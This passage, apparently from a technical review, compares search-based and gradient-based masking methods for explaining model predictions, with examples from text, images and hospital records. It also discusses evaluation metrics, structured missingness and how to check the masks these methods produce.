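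Crossover has an advantage over the local search here. Both methods first have to find a pair, which happens with about one random mask in 65. The local search then swaps one sentence at a time, and it has to accept swaps that leave the score unchanged because it would get stuck with one pair if it accepted only improvements. Crossover draws four of the eight sentences that its two parents remove.

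But a method without search does about as well. If 100 random masks each remove about half of the document, the four sentences score 0.2 each on average, and the others score zero, give or take 0.05. Removing the four highest-scoring sentences then usually solves the problem. This only works if the model's output is still meaningful when half the document is missing. Evolutionary search is therefore most useful when the important parts of the input matter in groups and the model's output stays meaningful only under small edits.

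Greedy methods, which add one feature at a time, can miss groups of features that matter only jointly. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) tested this on an artificial task with one such group and a distractor that is slightly useful alone. In 28 of 30 runs with explanations of three or more features, greedy selection took the distractor and stopped, with an error of 25%. A method that looks for joint effects found the right features in all 40 of its runs. These explanations cover a model's behaviour as a whole, but the same problem arises when explaining a single prediction. Many genetic algorithms would also have this problem, since adding part of the group doesn't improve fitness until the whole group is present.

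Other fields offer some evidence on how methods compare at equal budgets. *GRAPE* (2026) used a guided Bayesian method to search for small image changes that alter a classifier's prediction, with about 1,000 numbers to choose. Random search needed 9.4 times as many queries. *Stochastic Sequential Search in Very-High-Dimensional Feature Selection* (2026) compares searching over subsets of features with ranking features, for choosing a model's inputs before training. On the gisette dataset, the search beat the rankings on the criterion it was optimising at every budget tried. On held-out data, the remaining limit came mainly from the criterion rather than the search.

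### Training the model on edited inputs

Hase and colleagues also question what any of these searches measure. A text classifier normally trains on complete sentences, so a sentence with most of its words missing is an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's output on such an input depends partly on its random initial weights, so two networks that learned the same thing from the same data could get different explanations. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, and Hase and colleagues call explanations that break this expectation "socially misaligned".

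Their remedy is to also train the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, so that edited inputs are no longer new to it. They compared five ways of removing words and found that some produce more unusual inputs than others, so the choice of edit still matters.

An explanation of a retrained model may not hold for the model already in use, as with the ResNet that Jain and colleagues retrained on partly blacked-out images. Models for sparse medical records need retraining less, because their training data already contain many gaps. But a search can still combine removals into a pattern of gaps that no real patient has.

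### Counting the queries

The computation needed for one explanation can be estimated from published settings. A genetic algorithm runs the model once for each mask in each generation. Lu and colleagues used 100 masks in all their experiments, with 100 generations for hospital records, 200 for gestures and household energy use, and 500 for artificial data. A gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass. Salimans and colleagues saved two thirds of the computation by skipping the backward pass, which suggests that a gradient step takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

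| Method | Calculation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 98 sentences | 32 random deletions | 32 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 300 gradient steps | about 900 |
| Local search on text, one size | fixed budget | 1,000 |
| Greedy removal of 10 measurements from 252 | 252 + 251 + … + 243 | 2,475 |
| MOXIE | 50 masks × 50 generations | 2,500 |
| Fong and colleagues' mask, one area | 1,600 gradient steps | about 4,800 |
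| CGS-Mask, hospital records | 100 masks × 100 generations | 10,000 |
| CGS-Mask, artificial data | 100 masks × 500 generations | 50,000 |

These methods explain different models and produce different kinds of mask, so only large differences between them are meaningful. CGS-Mask needs about eleven times as much computation as the simplest gradient mask, but only about twice as much as a gradient mask of fixed area. The extra computation hardly matters when the model runs on the researcher's own computer. The 50,000 runs on artificial data took 20 to 24 seconds on a small graphics card. With a closed service that answers ten queries a second, the same runs would take 83 minutes, and the researcher would have to pay for every query.

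Lu and colleagues argue that the steady rise in fitness distinguishes their search from a random one, whose fitness would be noisy. Individual random masks do vary noisily in fitness, but the best fitness found so far can never fall, so a random search would also show a curve that rises and flattens. A fairer test would compare CGS-Mask with the best of 10,000 random masks, but their results don't include one. CGS-Mask would probably have done better, since the best of its initial masks had a fitness of only 0.003 and ten generations raised this to 0.025. A local search with 10,000 queries would be a much stronger baseline and, judging by the evidence from text, might do just as well as CGS-Mask.

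Evolutionary search is one of several workable options, and researchers should normally try sampling and local search first. If those methods find nothing and the model might be using measurements in groups, a genetic algorithm is a reasonable next step. Evolving a network makes more sense when one rule has to produce masks for thousands of records.

### Scores that a search can optimise

These comparisons also depend on how researchers score explanations. CGS-Mask, for example, optimises nearly the same quantity that its hospital test measures. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why researchers shouldn't search for the explanation with the best score, if that score measures the quality of an explanation.

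They did this for a sentiment classifier and film-review sentences averaging 19 words, using comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the score. Their *beam search* builds a ranking of the words, starting with the most important. At each step it tries every remaining word next and keeps the best $B$ partial rankings. With $B=1$ this is a greedy search, which takes about 380 queries for 19 words.

| Method | Score (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
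|---|---|---|
| Beam search, $B=100$ | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| Beam search, $B=1$ | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | not given |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | not given |

Greedy search captured most of the gain, which leaves little room for anything more elaborate on short sentences.

The search could score well by exploiting quirks of the measure, so Zhou and Shah tried the same explanations on other measures. To change the predicted class, they had to remove 25.2% of the words in beam search's order and 28.1% in LIME's. On a measure that compares the ranking with the effect of removing each word alone, beam search scored 0.438 and LIME 0.527. They also shuffled the rankings slightly, which should greatly worsen the scores of an explanation that depends on a few lucky combinations. Beam search's scores worsened slightly more than its rivals' on some measures, but it stayed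 ahead on those where it had led.

Their most informative test uses classifiers for which the important words are known. They gave the sentences random labels and inserted words that revealed the label, so an accurate classifier had to rely on those words. When they inserted single words, beam search and LIME both found all of them. When they inserted whole phrases into one class only, beam search placed 92% of the inserted words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. LIME did better when they inserted phrases into both classes, with 72% against 67% for beam search. LIME was also slightly ahead, with 63% against 60%, when small replacements such as "a" or "the" throughout the sentence revealed the label.

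In Zhou and Shah's results, optimising the score did no serious harm, but a lead of 0.071 on the score did not reliably produce a more accurate explanation. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the worry about overfitting to the measure is largely unfounded. The same caution applies to an evolved mask whose main success is a high score on its own fitness function.

### Effects that cancel out

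A score can also mislead when no method optimises it directly. Most tests on time series replace the top-ranked values all at once and measure how much the prediction changes. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that this lets values with opposite effects cancel each other out.

A made-up model has four inputs that change its output by 0.30, −0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. A perfect ranking puts the first two on top, but removing both moves the output by only 0.05. A bad ranking puts the last two on top, and removing both moves the output by 0.10, so it scores higher if rankings are judged by how far the output moves.

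The proposed replacement, *cumulative prediction difference*, removes the values one at a time and adds up the changes:

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes, $x_k$ is the input without its $k$ top-ranked values, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over the classes. For the single output in the example, the perfect ranking now scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and the bad one scores 0.10.

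Jang, Kim and Yang repeated the test on MIMIC-III mortality predictions with both measures, replacing values with zero. Higher is better in both columns:

| Method | Cross-entropy, 20% replaced at once | CPD, 50 values one by one |
|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 0.485 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.301 | 0.013 |
| TIMING | 0.136 | 0.366 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.132 | 0.342 |
| Dynamask | 0.131 | 0.052 |

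TIMING is a variant of Integrated Gradients that keeps random stretches of the series at their original values while it computes the gradients. Both TIMING and Integrated Gradients move from the lower half of the table to the top when the measure changes, while ContraLSP falls to the bottom. Much of the apparent progress in gradient-trained masks may therefore come from selecting values that all push the prediction in the same direction.

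A further experiment supports this. Integrated Gradients gives each value a positive or negative score, and researchers usually rank the values by the size of the score and ignore its sign. When the top 10% of values under this ranking were replaced, 97.4% of the model's predictions stayed the same. Jang, Kim and Yang then ranked the same scores with their signs, so that the top values all pushed the prediction the same way. Only 85.5% of predictions then stayed the same, a better result than ExtremalMask's 93.0%.

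The new measure, CPD, also has problems. Jang, Kim and Yang warn that a method can inflate it by alternating positive and negative values. It also disagrees with recall on artificial data, where the inputs that generated the data are known. On Switch-Feature, ContraLSP had a recall of 0.851 and TIMING 0.434, but TIMING had the higher CPD, at 0.208 against 0.158. Jang, Kim and Yang reply that a model need not rely on the inputs that generated the data, which is true but makes it hard to say which measure is right. CPD also requires an order in which to remove the values, which a yes-or-no mask such as CGS-Mask's doesn't provide.

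Cancellation also affects what an evolutionary search finds. In the four-input example, a search for the two inputs whose joint removal changes the output most would choose the first and either of the small ones, for a change of 0.35. It would leave out the second most influential input, which has an effect of −0.25. That pair does change the output most, but it is a poor list of what the model uses. Running the search twice, once for the largest fall in the output and once for the largest rise, would find both important inputs but take twice the computation.

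## Does a searched mask describe the model?

A search can find a mask that meets its objective without showing which part of the original photograph the classifier relied on. Fong and Vedaldi saw this when they trained a mask to stop a classifier from recognising a cup, and it produced elaborate swirls along the cup's rim. In a picture of a pole against the sky, another mask left the pole unchanged and added sharp marks to the sky. Both masks lowered the classifier's scores.

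A model may behave differently on edited inputs than on ordinary ones, and searching over edits makes this a bigger problem. Suppose one edited input in 1,000 produces an abnormal output. A researcher who tries a single edit probably won't see one, but a search with 10,000 queries will produce about ten, and its fitness function will favour the most extreme.

Fong and Vedaldi's remedies limit the patterns a mask can form. The coarse grid rules out fine swirls, the smoothness penalty discourages sharp marks, and the random shifts leave little benefit to a pattern that works only in one exact position. These limits also reduce detail. The masks did poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and smoothness penalties.

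An odd-looking mask can still describe the model correctly. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then edited the picture by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. The training photographs for that label apparently contain more spoons than jars.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found a more extreme case in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose replacement lowered the network's confidence least, until 5% remained. The remaining pixels look like meaningless dots, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the full pictures. The networks were much less accurate on random sets of 5% of the pixels. New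 networks trained only on the dots also did well on unseen pictures reduced in the same way, so Carter and colleagues conclude that the dots contain real patterns from the dataset.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of dots, and the choice itself could reveal the class. The dots are also specific to the network used to select them. That network classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly from the dots, compared with 25.8% for a second network of the same design. For one network design, the dots clustered along the bottom edge of the picture. Carter and colleagues traced this cluster to how their search broke ties, so it isn't evidence about the network.

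### Impossible records

Removing measurements can produce patient records that no hospital would, even though it can't draw swirls. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes 707 patients, all of whom had a blood pressure reading. More than 99% lacked a result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Removing every blood pressure reading from one of these records produces a record unlike any in the data, whereas a record with its C-reactive protein result removed is of a very common kind.

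Many results also appear or disappear together. *Learning from data with structured missingness* (Mitra, McGough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who uses a patient's age to decide whether to order a battery of tests. Suppose a laboratory always reports eight results from each blood sample. There are 256 ways to keep or remove the eight, but only two occur in practice, with all eight present or all eight missing. If a record contains ten such samples and a random mask removes each result with a probability of 10%, only about one mask in 4,600 leaves every sample either whole or gone. A genetic algorithm that treats each result separately would therefore use nearly all its queries on impossible records.

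*How Deep is your Guess?* (2024) tested models that fill gaps in medical records and found that their performance varied considerably depending on whether the missing data were single points, stretches of time or blocks. Tests with randomly missing values overestimated their performance. This evidence is indirect because these models estimate missing values instead of predicting outcomes, but it is a reason to doubt that a model responds to scattered gaps as it would to realistic ones.

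An obvious response is to restrict the search. The mask can have one entry for each order, blood sample or visit, so that all the results in a group are kept or removed together. If the 252 measurements in a typical sepsis record came from 60 such groups, the number of possible masks would fall from about $7 \times 10^{75}$ to about $10^{18}$, which would also make the search easier. Another option is to allow only patterns of missing values that occur in the data. This can apply to small units, such as which results from one sample appear together, but not to whole records. A record has 2,448 places for a measurement, so almost every patient's pattern is probably unique.

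Removing whole samples can't show which of the eight results mattered. A researcher can find out by replacing their values one at a time while leaving all eight entries in the record.

When later decisions depended on a test's result, even removing the whole order only approximates the record that would have existed without the test. *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) discusses a blood test for prostate cancer. After a normal result, doctors have less reason to repeat the test at the next visit. Without the first test, they would have been more likely to order the second. An edit that removes the first test leaves the second one missing too.

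Cutting off the end of a record avoids this difficulty. If a researcher removes everything after noon and runs the model as if it were noon, the input is exactly what the hospital's computer held at that time. But this edit tests only how much the model depends on recent measurements.

### Different masks with the same fitness

Restricting the search doesn't guarantee a single answer. For the hospital patient with fever, fast pulse and old age, two preservation masks tie for best, one that keeps fever and one that keeps pulse. Two runs with different random seeds could return different masks, and both would be correct but incomplete.

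Which masks tie depends on how the model combines its inputs. If the model needed both signs instead of either one, the best preservation mask would keep both, and the tie would be between deletion masks. Averaging the masks from many runs hides such ties. With the actual model, which needs only one sign, fever and pulse would each appear in about half of this patient's preservation masks, which could look like weak evidence for both.

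Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayoonpour (2023), in *Explaining Recommendation System Using Counterfactual Textual Explanations*, measured how much evolved masks vary. Their genetic algorithm deletes words from a product's description until a recommender system drops the product from a customer's list. They ran it ten times on each of ten examples per dataset and compared the masks by dividing the number of words in both masks by the number in either. They did the same for two gradient-based methods:

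| Text | Genetic algorithm, deletes words | Gradient-trained mask, deletes words | Gumbel-softmax, replaces words |
|---|---|---|---|
| mobile phones | 0.175 | 0.862 | 0.51 |
| CDs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Yelp businesses | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The evolved masks worked well despite their low overlap. For phones, deleting the marked words removed the product from the list in 89% of cases, and keeping only those words preserved the recommendation in 99.5%. These masks contained 16 words on average, and two masks of that size with an overlap of 0.175 share only about five. The gradient-trained masks needed only six words, so a longer search might have dropped some of the words they don't share.

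High overlap doesn't show that a mask is right, though. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) calls a method stable if its explanations don't vary between runs, and points out that methods with a fixed sequence of computations are stable by construction. A method that always returned fever for the hospital patient would be perfectly stable but never reveal the role of the pulse.

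The evidence from intensive care has a similar weakness. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes. For two patients, they compared the maps for consecutive predictions during an episode of failure. Maps from gradient methods and from methods that hide parts of the input changed markedly within five minutes, although the patient's condition had probably changed little. Yadav and Subbian prefer Dynamask and ExtremalMask, whose scores varied more smoothly and rose before the failure began.

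But smoothness is part of Dynamask's training objective, so a smooth mask is weak evidence about the model. Each mask method also produced a single map for the whole stay, so the study couldn't compare maps from consecutive predictions. It relies on visual inspection of two patients' maps and doesn't measure whether the smoother masks describe the model better.

A single mask can also look more certain than it is. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, address this by computing the mask many times with random parts of a network switched off. The masks were inconsistent across samples, so Yadav and Subbian added training penalties for variance and for entropy, which is high when mask entries are far from 0 and 1. Users can use the remaining variation to favor measurements with high scores and low uncertainty. However, a penalty on variance makes masks agree whether or not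 they are correct, so users also need to know how much the masks varied without it.

Retraining the model is a different test from rerunning the search. *When Attention Fails* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examined attention weights, which some researchers read as importance scores, in models for clinical time series. The weights for the same patient differed substantially across a thousand variants of a model. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) retrained networks on data from 13 coral samples and used gradients to select features. The selections overlapped hardly more than random ones, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06, where 1 means identical selections. These results are a reason not to treat an explanation of one model as a fact about the data. The explanation can still be correct for that model, because two networks with equal accuracy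 can rely on different inputs.

### Sufficient and necessary

A set of features is *sufficient* if keeping it alone preserves the model's decision, and *necessary* if removing it changes the decision. Suppose again that the hospital system sounds an alarm whenever the patient's score exceeds 0.5:

| Features in the mask | Score if only these stay | Score if only these go | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
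|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| age | 0.3 | 0.7 | no | no |
| fever, age | 0.9 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| fever, pulse | 0.7 | 0.3 | yes | yes |

A search for a small sufficient set would return fever, but it would not show that the alarm would also sound without fever. Only fever and pulse together pass both tests.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that explanation methods for time series concentrate too much on sufficiency. They replace hidden values with random draws, so they define both properties as probabilities. Let $\hat y$ be the original class, $\hat y_{\text{keep}}$ the class when only the marked values stay, and $\hat y_{\text{remove}}$ the class when only the marked values go. The probability that a mask is both necessary and sufficient is

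$$\text{PNS} = P\big(\hat y_{\text{keep}} = \hat y \;\text{ and }\; \hat y_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat y\big)$$

TimePNS first trains a mask for sufficiency. It then compresses the series into a few hidden factors and changes them one at a time. For each change, it works out how the effect would spread to later times and records how far the class probability falls. The factors whose changes cause the largest falls guide a second round of training.

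Ma and colleagues used three methods to each mark half of the values in one recording from an epilepsy dataset, and all three masks were sufficient. Replacing the values that TimeX marked lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. Ma and colleagues also found that, in five of six comparisons, the values that only TimePNS marked usually had more effect than those that only TimeX or TimeX++ marked.

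TimePNS may still miss the kind of redundancy in the hospital example. It changes one factor at a time, so fever and pulse could both receive low scores unless changing one also changes the other. A search that removes groups of measurements can test the pair directly.

"Sufficient" can also have several meanings. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three. A set of features can be sufficient if the decision stays the same when fixed values replace the other features, if it probably stays the same when random values replace them, or if it stays the same for every replacement value within some range. Fever is sufficient in all three senses, because the score never falls below 0.7 while fever is present. For neural networks, the paper proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally intractable under each definition, and that even approximating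 its size is hard. If a search returns a sufficient set of ten measurements, a smaller one may therefore exist.

Sometimes no part of the input is fully sufficient. Weinbauer (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, calculates upper limits on the sufficiency any method can achieve on a given task. Full sufficiency was impossible on most of the language, protein and molecule datasets tested. A low sufficiency score may therefore be due to the task rather than a poor search.

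### What the model uses and what affects the patient

If removing a test from a record lowers the predicted risk, the model's output depends on that test being in the record. It doesn't follow that ordering the test affects the patient. A made-up hospital shows the difference:

| Patient's appearance | Patients | Share tested | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| ill | 200 | 90% | 30% |
| well | 800 | 10% | 5% |

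Of the 260 patients who have the test, 22.3% die, compared with 5.7% of the 740 without it. A model whose only input is whether the test is in the record would learn these two rates, so removing the test from the record would lower the predicted risk of death by 16.6 percentage points. But cancelling the test itself would save nobody if it doesn't change anyone's treatment, and would increase deaths if it prompts useful treatment.

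*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. When doctors' decisions to order a test depend on the quantity it measures, the records can't show how much of the information about the outcome comes from the result and how much from the decision to order the test. This is because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been. Comparing hospitals doesn't solve the problem, since outcomes can differ with patients and practice even when the biology is the same.

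This limit applies to the outcome, not to a model's output, where comparing removal with replacement can still separate the two. The bias that Moebus and colleagues report in a sepsis model is also a finding about the model. To learn how ordering a test affects patients, researchers need ordering to vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition, as in a randomised trial. Shahin and colleagues recommend such variation where possible.

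### Checking a mask

The simplest check compares the mask with random masks of the same size. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* for nine combinations of a hospital prediction task and a model. Their score rewards both sufficiency and a large change in the prediction when inputs are removed. LIME and DeepLIFT (which passes differences in activation back through the network) each scored below random rankings in three of the nine combinations. Integrated Gradients and SHAP never did. LIME had only 200 samples per explanation, which may partly explain its poor results.

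A searched mask should easily beat random ones because the search selected it for its effect, so the comparison proves little unless the searched mask loses, which would be a serious failure. The random masks should have the same structure as the searched one, such as the same number of whole blood samples from the same part of the stay. A harder test, similar to Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts, is to add one random sample to the mask or drop one from it and see whether most of the effect remains.

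Users should also repeat the search with perhaps ten seeds and report the different masks with their effects. Measurements that appear in every mask may well be ones the model needs. If the masks differ but all work, the user can remove all the measurements they contain at once to see whether the masks substitute for each other. If the masks' effects differ widely, some runs probably stopped too early.

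Planted dependencies test whether the search can find a known answer. Zhou and Shah planted words in training data, but a user of a closed model can do something similar without retraining. A small program can pass each record to the model and add 0.2 to the model's score if the record contains a lactate test from the last six hours. The program and the model form a new model with one known dependency, which the search should find if the added 0.2 is large compared with the model's other effects. The user should also try a harder version that adds 0.2 if *either* of two tests is present, because a search that passes the first version can fail this one.

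The last check runs the same search on a model with random weights, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi did for photographs. The masks should change markedly. A customer who can't alter a closed model's weights can instead train a simple substitute on records with shuffled outcomes, which leave it nothing real to learn. The search will still return masks for the substitute. If those masks remove the same last few hours of the record as the real model's masks, the cause may be the search or the edit rather than anything the real model learned.
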